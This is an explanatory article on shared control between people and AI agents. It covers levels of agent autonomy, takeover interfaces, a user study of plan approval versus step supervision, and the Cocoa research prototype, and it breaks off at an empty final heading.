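# Shared control and takeover in human-agent collaboration

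## What it means to share control of a task with an agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, an editor or a terminal. A human shares control with an agent when the human can reassign parts of the task, edit the agent's work and take over while the task is running. Shared control lies between code-completion tools, which act only while the user is working, and fully automatic systems, which take a request and return a result. Commercial agents now offer parts of shared control, and most research on it comes from the study of human-computer interaction and human-robot teams.

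### One request, two agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) follows a single request through several designs. A user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent shares a computer with the user and can operate a graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The designs all use the same model, tools and computer, but differ in how the user can step in.

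In one design, the user directs the agent through messages and comments. The agent drafts a plan, a readable list or graph of the steps that will complete the task. In one example, the plan contains a broad literature review, closer reading of a few works, research questions and a search for data. The user asks to see the questions before any quantitative analysis, so the agent regenerates the plan without the data search. As it works, the agent asks which areas to explore further and checks its references with the user. It collects its findings in a document that the user can comment on. The user can also pause the agent, request changes to earlier work and have it rerun steps, but cannot take over a step or freely rewrite the agent's text.

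In the other design, the user edits the plan directly and divides up the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user works on the hypotheses and analyses datasets. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent notifies the user, who decides the agent can skip it. Both add their findings to a shared document, where the user can edit what the agent wrote. If the agent loops endlessly on a search or cites papers that do not exist, the user can take over its work and finish it.

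If the agent copies a wrong figure from one of the reports, a user limited to messages has to describe the mistake, wait for a new version and check it, while a user with editing rights can correct the figure in seconds. But an outline that the agent wrote an hour earlier may be based on the old number. The outline is then a stale step, meaning a finished or planned step that depends on something that has since changed. Someone has to notice that the outline is stale, and a user who fixed a single figure may not think to check.

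### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of agent, name each level after the user's role, and list the controls an agent at that level must have. The message-driven agent and the editable one are at adjacent levels.

| User's role | How the economic-impact report comes about | Controls the agent must have |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests search queries, summarises pages on request and completes code | Planning stays with the user; the agent acts only on the user's call or approval |
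| Collaborator | User and agent divide the steps, work in parallel and write in one document | Control passes from agent to user and back; both have a shared representation of progress |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Ways to draw out detailed feedback, beyond a simple yes or no |
| Approver | The agent displays its plan without inviting comment, and stops for passwords, access keys and a decision on the report's format | Requests for approval of consequential actions, under conditions the user can set |
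| Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its activity log | An emergency off-switch |

A human collaborator is easy to confuse with a consultant, because the agent can look cooperative with either. A consultant can see the plan, read the document as it grows, answer questions and press pause, all without direct control over the work. With a collaborator, control can pass in both directions between human and agent, and the two have a shared representation, a view of the task state that both can read and change. The task state is everything needed to continue the task: the goal, the plan, who holds each step, the outputs so far and the actions already taken in the world. A progress bar shows some of the task state, but it is not a shared representation because the human cannot edit it to correct the task.

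Feng and colleagues leave open two hard problems: how an agent should handle a consultant's requested change when it sets off a cascade of others, and how it should respond to a collaborator's edits and takeovers. The collaborator's case looks harder, since users usually give a reason in a message but often give none when they edit. If the user deletes a paragraph on wages, the agent cannot tell from the deletion alone whether the evidence was poor, the topic was out of scope or the paragraph belonged elsewhere.

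A higher level is not always better. Feng and colleagues see a case for collaboration when an agent fails at certain kinds of task, or when people benefit from doing some of the work themselves, as when learning a language. They placed OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, and Cocoa, a research prototype, at the collaborator level, and Gemini Deep Research at the consultant level. They based these placements on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, and adding a single button could move a product from one level to the other.

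### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. They distinguish this from capability, which benchmarks measure, so a stronger model does not have to reduce its user's role. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may process calculations all day without supervision.

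Their proposed test fits this claim less well than their examples do. In the test, called an assisted evaluation, an agent first attempts benchmark tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as an observer-level agent. If it falls short, a standby user offers approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on how much involvement it needed to pass. Because the procedure measures how much help an agent needs, a capable agent with a full set of takeover controls could pass unaided and be labeled observer-level, even though its user could have taken over at any time. To find out whether control is shared, an evaluator has to examine what the user can do, including powers the user never exercises during a successful run.

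### Ways of stepping in

Five kinds of intervention recur in agent interfaces, and they differ in when they happen and in who does the work afterwards.

The agent still does the work under plan approval, action approval and steering. In plan approval, the human accepts or edits the plan before the agent starts to act, as when the user removes the quantitative step from the economic-impact plan. Action approval is narrower because the agent asks permission for one particular action just before taking it. For example, the approver-level agent asks the user to confirm a casual, bullet-pointed format before compiling its findings. In steering, the human changes the agent's course during a run by sending a new instruction, such as a comment that asks for more reading on wages.

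The best source on interruption and takeover is *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), in which Feng, Kim and colleagues examined the interfaces of 22 agentic systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. They read the papers, watched demonstrations, tested systems directly where possible and grouped screenshots of interface elements into six design patterns. One pattern is control transfer, whose milder form is interruption. The user pauses or stops the agent during a run, perhaps because it keeps reopening the same search page. Takeover goes further, with the user doing part of the agent's work directly in the same workspace.

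The systems in that study let the user take over either the agent's environment or a step of its plan. In Operator, the user hovers over the agent's browser and takes control of it, and in Orca, a research prototype for web browsing, the user hovers over the agent's cursor. Cocoa instead has a toggle that assigns a step of the plan to the agent or to the user. Taking over the browser helps with whatever is on the screen at that moment, while reassigning a step can settle in advance who will, for example, analyse the data.

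When a user stops an agent, the system has to deal with any action already in progress, as the interface study by Feng and colleagues points out. It might abort at once or finish the current step, and after a takeover it may need a safe way to roll back. Depending on that choice, an agent halfway through submitting a form could leave behind a duplicate, a partial record or nothing at all. The study is an inventory of existing controls and how they look, so it does not measure whether users reach for them in time. Feng and colleagues nevertheless want regulators to consider requiring these patterns, because developers might otherwise drop them for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test.

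A person who only approves a plan may have finished their part before the agent has done anything. Ongoing control lets them inspect, correct, reassign or take over the task at any point during the run. The difference matters more as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, and in May 2026 it reached the limit of reliable measurement at 16 hours of human expert work. A user who approves a plan for a job that long will discover many of the plan's faults only after the agent has begun. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

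### Older roots

The idea that people and software should take turns leading a task is much older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz tried to settle a dispute between researchers who wanted software agents to act for users and those who wanted better tools for direct manipulation. His twelve principles combine the two approaches. Several anticipate shared control: users should be able to start and stop an automated service directly, a poor guess should do little harm, and user and agent should be able to refine a result together. His test system, LookOut, read an email, guessed the date and time of a proposed meeting and filled in a calendar entry, which the user could edit before saving. When it could not identify a time, it opened the calendar to the most likely day, week or month.

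Horvitz also gave a rule for when software should act unasked. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *b* the benefit of acting when the user does want it, and *c* the cost of acting when the user does not, each in comparison with doing nothing. Acting and waiting have equal expected value at

*p\** = *c* / (*b* + *c*),

and the system should act only above that threshold. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system needs more than 90 percent confidence. LookOut had an intermediate option as well, which was to ask. The rule explains why an agent might search freely and yet stop before sending an email, though it covers one decision at a time and says little about a plan with forty dependent steps.

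Grosz and Kraus (1996) study such plans in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*. Their main example is two people, Kate and Dan, cooking dinner together. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert jointly. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, but they cannot both use the same pan at once. For the dessert, each must know in detail how they will make it. Grosz and Kraus set three requirements for a collaborative plan. The participants must mutually believe in a recipe, which may be partial. They must intend that the whole action succeed and that their partners succeed in their parts. They must also have individual or joint plans for the component actions.

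In Grosz and Kraus's account, plans stay partial while people act on them, and a plan can become less complete again when someone proves unable to do an assigned part. A single approval at the start of a task shared with an agent therefore covers only what the parties have worked out by then. Grosz and Kraus also distinguish contracting out, as when Kate pays a garage to change her oil, from cooking together. They concluded that abilities for collaboration "cannot be patched on, but must be designed in from the start". Their model describes beliefs and intentions in formal logic, as a specification for designers, and does not cover what a person should see on a screen.

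*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from interdependence, the relationships by which partners manage what each needs from the other, and derives three requirements from it. Observability means making visible to others the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on those actions when they plan their own. Directability means being able to direct others and be directed by them, through commands and role assignments but also through warnings or suggestions. All three apply to the human as well as the machine. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so the designer aims for enough of each to support the chosen relationships.

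One of their examples shows why a task still needs coordination after it has been divided up. A blind person who relies on a guide dog for navigation also needs a way to control where the dog leads, a need that did not exist before the partnership. Similarly, a user who delegates the literature review to an agent now needs to know what the agent has read and to be able to redirect it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already objected in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that levels of autonomy are an insufficient model for human-machine teams, largely because they neglect this interdependence.

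The objection partly applies to the five roles. Calling the user a "collaborator" describes their general standing but leaves out that their dataset analysis may depend on a summary the agent is still revising. The roles are still useful for sorting systems by the powers they give people, but judging a particular system requires looking at what happens between the steps.

### Five questions for any agent

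A useful view shows the human the state of the task and the steps the agent intends to take next. Someone reading a scrolling log of clicks may miss that the agent has dropped a source, even if the log contains every event.

The human may be able to change the goal, the plan, the finished outputs or the workspace itself. Many agents accept edits to the plan before the run and only messages once it starts, so a description of shared control has to include when each kind of change is possible.

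Reallocation means moving a step of the task from the agent to the human, or from the human to the agent. The human may start it, or the agent may ask for help, for example at a paywall. If people can take over only when the agent invites them, takeover depends on the agent recognizing that it has gone wrong.

The agent needs to find out what has changed, especially at handback, when control returns to it after a takeover. Attribution, a record of which changes the human made and which the agent made, can keep the agent from overwriting a deliberate correction. The agent may then need to replan, which means rewriting the remaining steps after a result, an edit or a failure, and it has to identify which finished steps are stale.

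A checkpoint is a saved task state that the work can return to. Returning to it can restore yesterday's draft of the economic-impact report, along with the plan and the division of labour. If the agent has since emailed that draft to a colleague, however, this will not retrieve the email.

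## The Plan-Then-Execute experiment on approving plans and supervising steps

Products usually combine plan approval with supervision of the run, which makes it hard to tell how much each helps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated the two. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying off a credit card. Some could edit the plan before the run, some could check each action during it, some could do both, and some neither. Editing fixed a few runs of one bad plan but made several good plans worse. Neither ability made people better at judging when to trust the agent.

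### Four groups and six tasks

The agent wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of steps. Each top-level step became one action, such as calling a function that creates an alarm, and the smaller steps under it supplied the details. Participants with control of the plan could add, delete, rewrite and split steps before the run. Participants who supervised the run saw each proposed action on a card. They could let it proceed, send written feedback to get a new proposal, or pick an action from a list and fill in its parameters themselves. They could also have the agent redo a step after seeing the result.

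He and colleagues recruited all participants through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and paid them £8.10 an hour plus £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result. The final analysis included 63 participants who could neither edit plans nor supervise steps, 64 who could only supervise steps, 61 who could only edit plans and 60 who could do both.

The tasks came from UltraTool, a dataset for testing how language models use tools. Nine people in a pilot rated how risky it would be to rely on the agent for each task. The three high-risk tasks were exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair. The three low-risk tasks were setting alarms, booking a return flight and planning a week in Japan. Every high-risk task started from a flawed plan and every low-risk task from a correct one, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of risk and plan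 quality.

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement in full detail. They judged each run by whether it reached a correct result, ignoring harmless extra actions such as a second flight search, and more strictly by whether its actions matched a reference sequence. Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. Trust in a plan counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Participants also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and similar factors.

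This design gives people plenty of control over single actions but very little over the task as a whole. A participant can take over a step by filling in the action by hand, but the agent then moves on to the next step of the same plan. Participants cannot revise the plan once the run has started, and some asked for an undo function.

### What happened when people stepped in

Most participants used the control they were given. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 supervisors intervened in at least one action. Supervisors specified an action themselves more often (445 times) than they sent the agent written feedback (254 times).

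The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with a correct result in each group.

| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Neither power | Supervised steps | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Television repair | 3 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms | 5 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Return flight | 5 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
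| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant, and the individual tasks are more informative. In the currency task, the user asked to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions under one top-level step, but each top-level step produced only one action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and a few did. Those who only supervised the run could not add the missing transaction, and all of them failed.

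Editing made each of the three correct plans worse on average. The clearest harm came in the alarm task, where the user wanted to wake at 7:30 every weekday but have Thursday's alarm moved to 8 p.m. The plan's average score fell from 5.0 to 4.3 among participants who could edit it but not supervise the run, and their success rate was 75 percent, compared with 95 percent for participants who left everything to the agent. A user could cause this kind of harm by deleting the step that cancels Thursday's morning alarm, assuming that setting a new time replaces the old one, which would leave Thursday with two alarms. Participants used the delete button more than any other editing button, 394 times, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one.

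Some of the decline in scores was built into the experiment, because the score of a plan that already had the top mark could only stay the same or fall. Participants may also have taken the presence of an editor as a hint that something needed editing. The harm was still real, because more of the alarms were wrong.

Supervising steps clearly helped in one task, the trip to Japan. The agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, and participants who checked the itinerary against the request could override the choice. Among people who had not edited the plan, success rose from 6 to 23 percent with supervision.

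He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings steadier benefits than involvement in planning. The table only partly supports that conclusion. Among participants who had not edited the plan, supervision raised success only for the trip to Japan. Among those who had edited it, the ones who also supervised did better on five of the six tasks. Perhaps checking each step let them catch problems caused by their own edits, though most of these differences are too small to be sure of.

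### Trust in plans that look right

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, 89 and 80 percent trusted the currency plan, which never produced a correct result for either group. In the same groups, 90 and 97 percent trusted the television repair plan, and fewer than half of those runs succeeded. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans because their structure was clear and logical. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

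Editing did not correct this. Calibrated trust in plans was 51 percent for participants with neither power and 50 percent in each of the other groups. Participants who reported more familiarity with automated assistants were slightly worse at telling correct executions from incorrect ones.

The measure of trust calibration is a little harsh. The credit card plan scored 3 because it lacked a step to look up the full card number, so anyone who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. Yet when nobody intervened, 79 percent of participants trusted the plan and 78 percent of the runs were correct. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust.

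The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and acted on simulated services. Current models are far more capable, so the success rates in the table are weak evidence of how well today's agents would perform. The currency failure also depended on the rule of one action per top-level step. An agent allowed to take two actions would probably have completed both transactions from the same plan. Participants had none of their own money at stake.

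The findings about trust probably carry over better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A plan awaiting approval resembles the code with the hidden defect because nothing has run yet, so nothing has visibly failed.

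### How a careful reader can approve a bad run

Reading the plans more carefully would not have prevented every failure in the experiment. He and colleagues found that 235 of the 717 cases in which the plan had the top score, about a third, still ended in a wrong result. In just under half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but got a parameter wrong, such as a date or an account. In almost as many, it failed to produce a valid action, an error that newer models should make less often.

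Sometimes an important fact turns up only during the run, so the plan cannot include it. In the flight task, the plan was to search for morning flights from London to Amsterdam, select a suitable one and book it. Suppose the search finds a cheap flight at six in the morning and another at eleven for four times the price. The user approved "a suitable flight" before seeing either option and could not have learned of this choice by rereading the plan.

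The agent can also carry out a correct plan wrongly. The plan for Japan said the agent would show the user the possible itineraries and ask them to select one, so anyone who had read it closely would have expected to be asked. In the automatic run that He and colleagues print in full, the agent selected the first route itself and booked hotels along it, although the second route was the one that fitted the request.

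A short step in a plan can also involve many actions. If an approved plan ends with "send the report to the team", the agent has to export the document, look up the team's mailing list, choose between two lists with similar names, write a covering note, attach the file and send it. It might pick a list of sixty people when the user meant only six colleagues. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call.

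Spelling out every action in the plan would be a poor remedy, because the same review warns that someone shown hundreds of calls may miss the one that matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft Research, in which detailed logs overwhelmed participants but summaries of the process could hide errors in the execution. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the last study, a redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

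### The case for approval

The best argument for approving a plan is that mistakes are easiest to fix before the agent starts work. Splitting the currency step in the plan takes a click and a line of typing. If the user discovers after the run that the dollars were never sold, they have to place a new order at the current exchange rate. Changing the route through Japan is just as easy in the plan, but much harder once the agent has booked a week of hotels.

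Runs with better plans also succeeded more often. Only 1.8 percent of runs succeeded when the plan scored 1 or 2, compared with 59 percent when it scored 3 or 4 and 66.7 percent when it scored 5. These figures mix different tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of the plan, but they suggest that reviewers help most by catching serious faults, such as a missing requirement, and much less by refining a decent plan. The alarm task showed that such refinement can also do harm.

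Approving a plan also lets the user do something else afterward. They know in advance when they will need to review the plan, and can give it their full attention then. Supervising a run is harder to fit into a day. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that most tools for overseeing agents assume the user has time for a deliberate inspection, but many of an agent's pauses are short and unpredictable.

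Experienced users combine planning with other forms of oversight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from a single technology company. They found that the developers worked out plans with their agents, set limits in advance, monitored runs and reviewed the finished work. Plan modes in coding tools make joint planning a built-in feature.

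Agents could make better use of the approval step. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent checks a plan for ambiguity before running it. If an unresolved choice has real consequences, the agent asks the user before starting any work that depends on the answer. For the flight to Amsterdam, it could ask whether price matters more than the time of day. At the end of the run, the agent also reviews any material adjustments it made along the way. This should help with choices the agent can foresee, but it will do little about mistakes the agent does not recognise.

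He et al. propose showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, so that users can see what their edits would do. They also suggest a trial run in simulation, after which the user decides where to get involved. One participant wanted to go back and forth between planning and testing, which is close to how Cocoa works.

### What constant supervision costs

Supervising every step would catch some of the errors that approval misses, but in the experiment it increased people's effort and affected how well they felt they had performed. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Participants who could do both took long enough that He and colleagues paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected thirty.

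Involvement also made people less confident, in the planning if they edited plans and in the execution if they supervised it. Calibrated trust did not improve, so the doubt seems to have fallen on good and bad work alike, rather than mainly on the bad plans and wrong results, where it would have been welcome.

The experiment used six small tasks in a single session. On longer jobs, users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Each decision can require them to keep in mind the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions, and current interfaces give them little help with that. For something as simple as setting an alarm, supervising the agent may take more effort than doing the task by hand.

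Research on automated driving shows how well people take over suddenly after they have stopped paying attention. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles, mostly about cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to resume control. In one analysis they cite, which covers 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Experimenters commonly allow seven seconds, and there is evidence that drivers still understand the situation poorly by then. Demanding side tasks tend to slow drivers down, and long stretches of passive monitoring tire them. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, a driving simulator study with 32 participants, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that frequent switching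 between side tasks also affected takeovers. Liang and colleagues report that more warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

The comparison with software fails on timing, because a car on a motorway reaches the roadworks whether or not its driver is ready, whereas most software agents can stop before an action and wait for hours. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review in which the system pauses the action, gives the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes. A user who returns to a paused agent still has to work out what it has been doing. The agent also has to stop before acting, which it did not do when it chose the wrong route through Japan.

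Some software tasks are also time-sensitive. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) deals with screens that change while an agent is still thinking. In one test, a colour-matching game, the agent decided to click a cyan square but took 5.8 seconds to issue the click. By then the squares had rotated and the click would have landed on orange, so a monitoring program discarded it and the agent chose again from the current screen. The same problem could arise more slowly for an agent that has put an airline seat on hold, if the hold expires before the user answers its request for approval.

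## Cocoa, a plan whose steps and outputs both sides can edit

Cocoa, a research prototype for scientists, lets users edit the plan throughout the run, whereas participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment could change it only before the agent began to follow it. Users can rewrite a step after seeing what the previous one produced, correct the results of a finished step, or take over a step from the agent. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and two studies of it. In the first, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat assistant but no more useful. In the second, seven of them used it for a week on their own projects. The work on the five user roles placed Cocoa at the collaborator level, but Feng, one of Cocoa's designers, also led that work.

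### A question in a project document

Before building Cocoa, the team studied nine PhD students and the documents they use to run their projects, which held meeting notes, to-do lists, open questions and links to other files. Each student also developed a research idea with an improvised assistant. A team member typed the student's requests into Perplexity AI, a search chatbot, and pasted the answers into a second document. All nine wanted help finding and understanding literature, but they preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said of reading and tinkering that "the process is as helpful as the final result". Another worried about losing a sense of ownership if the AI made the bigger decisions.

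Feng and colleagues explain the finished system through Nora, an invented researcher. Her project document contains a question she does not know how to approach: in what new ways could AI agents interactively elicit human feedback? She highlights the question and calls the agent. The agent reads the question and the rest of the document, then offers a few alternative plans. Nora picks one that starts by listing more detailed concepts, because that lets her adjust the searches that follow. The plan appears in her document as a bulleted list.

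Nora uses the toggle on each step to give the agent laborious, low-risk work, such as searching for papers. She chooses the seed papers (the few known papers from which a wider search starts) and finds connections between papers herself.

When the agent writes the plan, it suggests whether the agent or the user should do each step. An earlier version of the paper (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024, *Cocoa*) prints the language model's instructions for this. The model should keep plans short, ideally under five steps, and leave higher-level reasoning and synthesis to the user. It also scores each step from −1 (the agent should do it) to 1 (the user should do it).

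Nora edits the steps as she would any other list. She can reword a step, delete it with the backspace key, add one below it or ask for alternatives. Sometimes she edits a step and the steps after it no longer fit. Suppose one step lists seed papers and the next looks for papers related to them. If Nora changes the first step to list prominent authors instead, the second has no seed papers to work from. Cocoa detects the mismatch and replaces the steps after the edited one with new ones that fit.

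### Running the steps

A mark beside each step shows its status. A bullet point means the step has not run, a spinner means it is running, a question-mark badge means it needs the user, and a checkmark means it is complete.

Nora can run the steps one at a time or continuously. In a continuous run, the agent works until it finishes the plan or reaches a step assigned to her, which Cocoa highlights in orange. Partway through, she can press one button to pause the run after the current step or another to run all the remaining steps. If the agent fails at a step, perhaps because it finds no papers, Cocoa alerts her so that she can do the step herself or have the agent try again.

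Much of this comes from computational notebooks, in which data scientists write code in separate cells and see each cell's result beneath it. Notebooks let users run cells in any order, so someone can change the third cell, rerun only the fifth and get a result that does not match the code on the page. Feng and colleagues do not let users run Cocoa's steps out of order, because a step may rely on the outputs of earlier ones.

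Cocoa keeps the steps in order, so when Nora changes a search and reruns it, the agent reruns the rest of the plan with the new results, even the steps that didn't need them. This is a crude but fairly safe way to deal with stale steps. The extra work does little harm in Cocoa, whose agent searches, reads and summarises papers, but if a plan included sending an email, the agent could send it twice. Instead of relying on step order, AMBIPOM, another prototype, tracks which steps depend on which.

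### Correcting what the agent found

When the agent finishes a paper search, Nora opens the results in a sidebar and removes a few older papers from a less relevant venue. She can also add papers the agent missed. The sidebar's layout depends on the type of output. Papers, authors and topics appear as cards she can add or delete, with a built-in search of Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature. Entities (lists of short items such as search queries or research questions) appear as editable labels, and text appears in a text box.

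These corrections carry forward because the agent reads the outputs of earlier steps when it starts a new one. If Nora deletes two papers, the agent writes a later summary from the shorter list, and she does not have to tell it about the change. Handback works the same way after a step she has done herself. If she reviews the topics the agent listed and adds some papers a collaborator once recommended, the agent continues from her list as it would from its own.

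As with any deletion, though, the agent does not learn why Nora removed the older papers. If she reruns the search, it could return similar papers unless she adds her criterion to the step.

An indicator appears beneath a step once someone has edited its output. Together with the agent and user labels, it provides rough attribution. Nora can see who was responsible for each step and which outputs someone later changed, but Feng and colleagues do not describe a record of the individual changes.

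In the earlier version by Feng and colleagues, the agent would also pause and ask for confirmation at any agent step whose output the user had edited more than twice. The published walkthrough no longer includes this rule. The rule was a sensible use of the user's edits, because someone who keeps correcting the same step has probably found something the agent does badly.

Planning and execution mix most freely once the run is under way. Nora notices an interesting author in the results, so she rewrites the next step to look for that author's papers and reruns it. She finds the agent's account of common themes shallow, so she assigns that step to herself, reads the papers and writes down her own insights. The next step now seems repetitive, so she deletes it. When the plan is complete, the agent rewrites the last output to answer her original question more directly and puts it in a panel below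 the plan.

### Sixteen researchers and a chat assistant

Between October and December 2024, Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat assistant. The 16 participants, 14 PhD students and two postdocs, worked in computer science or nearby fields. Each participant used both systems, and half started with Cocoa. They worked on open questions from their own project documents. Both systems ran the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same tools for searching and summarising papers. With the chat assistant, participants typed requests beside an ordinary document editor.

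The table shows the share of each roughly 25-minute session that participants spent on three kinds of activity, followed by their median ratings on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting outputs | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Planning, or asking the chat for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing outputs and doing user steps, or asking the chat to revise its output | 15.2% | 3.1% |
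| Steerability | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of use | 4 | 4.5 |
| General utility | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With Cocoa, participants spent about five minutes less looking at outputs and three minutes more working on them. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in planning time is not. The 15.2 percent includes any steps that participants did themselves, which had no equivalent in the chat. Most participants gave every step to the agent, so editing outputs probably accounts for most of that figure.

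Feng and colleagues see this as a move from passive reading to active engagement, which is plausible. But spending less time inspecting isn't necessarily an improvement. A list of cards may be quicker to check than paragraphs of chat, or people may have checked it less thoroughly. The study did not measure how many of the agent's errors they caught.

Participants rated steerability by how much they agreed with one statement, "I could easily steer the system towards doing something helpful." Cocoa scored significantly higher than the chat (p = 0.005), and no participant rated it lower. General utility, which combined three ratings of how useful and insightful the outputs were, did not differ significantly between the two systems. Ease of use did not either, but with 16 participants this is weak evidence that the systems were equally easy to use, and the chat's median was half a point higher.

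### What participants changed

The participants completed 86 steps in Cocoa. They edited 28 of them (32.6 percent) and reassigned 15 (17.4 percent). They also added 12 steps and deleted four, and the system replanned 14 times. The paper's text also gives 32.6 percent for edited steps, but its table gives 36.5 percent, which doesn't match these counts.

The agent returned an average of 12.9 items per step, such as papers or search queries, and participants deleted 2.1 of them. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was reasonably precise, but participants may also have overlooked some bad items or had no time to remove them. Most participants in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment trusted the flawed plans, so a participant's decision to keep an item is poor evidence that it was right.

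In interviews, participants explained some of their edits. One reran a paper search to cover the venues they preferred, and the resulting changes made the final output more relevant. Another removed a step about autonomous vehicles because it was a distraction. A third read the agent's summaries and then added a step asking for possible next steps. These participants could see results before they had settled the whole plan.

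Many participants ran the steps one at a time so that they could check each output before the agent built on it. Two of them tidied a list of papers before going on. One explained that correcting an early step after a full run would mean rerunning everything after it. Others preferred the continuous mode because the agent could work ahead while they read, which saved time if they found nothing to correct.

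Familiarity with the topic also affected the choice. In the earlier version by Feng and colleagues, one participant said they ran the steps together because they already knew what kinds of papers to expect, but would have run them one at a time on an unfamiliar topic. This seems a sensible way to divide attention, though people do not always recognize when they know too little about a topic.

### A week of real projects

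Most participants in the lab study gave the agent every step, including the higher-level ones that the plan had assigned to the user. Some were curious what the agent would do, and one said there was too little time to work on steps themselves. The study is therefore poor evidence of how researchers would divide work that mattered to them.

Feng and colleagues invited all 16 to use Cocoa on a current project for seven days, with a suggested minimum of 90 minutes over the week. Seven accepted. According to the logs, all seven used it fairly regularly, and each gave a half-hour interview at the end. They now kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, writing, experiments, close reading and the central ideas of the research. Feng and colleagues give no counts for this shift, which they attribute to greater familiarity with the agent and more time to think about which steps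 to keep.

Participants gave several reasons for doing a step themselves. One often took the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, which nobody had done before, and they did not trust the agent with it. Another had conducted interviews that the agent had no information about. This participant had the agent find the key literature, took a step to add details from their notes, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both. They said they would have given the agent more steps if the project had been at an earlier stage.

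A better model might weaken the first of these reasons. It would help less with the second, because someone would still have to tell the agent what was in the notes. It also wouldn't satisfy the student in the early interviews who valued reading and tinkering as a source of ideas, because that student would lose the source if the agent did the step, however well it did it.

Participants agreed that Cocoa was most useful for finding and synthesising literature. One estimated that Cocoa took about a minute to summarise 20 papers, which would have taken them a day. This speed suits early exploration, where a missed paper may turn up later, better than a finished review. Nobody in the study systematically checked the summaries for errors.

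Feng and colleagues give two further reasons for user steps. Running agents takes money and time, so a person may prefer to do a short step themselves. A person can also assign themselves a risky step in advance, such as one that involves a password, even if the agent could do it. This avoids the approval fatigue caused by requests at every step, but only for risks that someone can recognise in the plan.

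### Hidden context and lost steps

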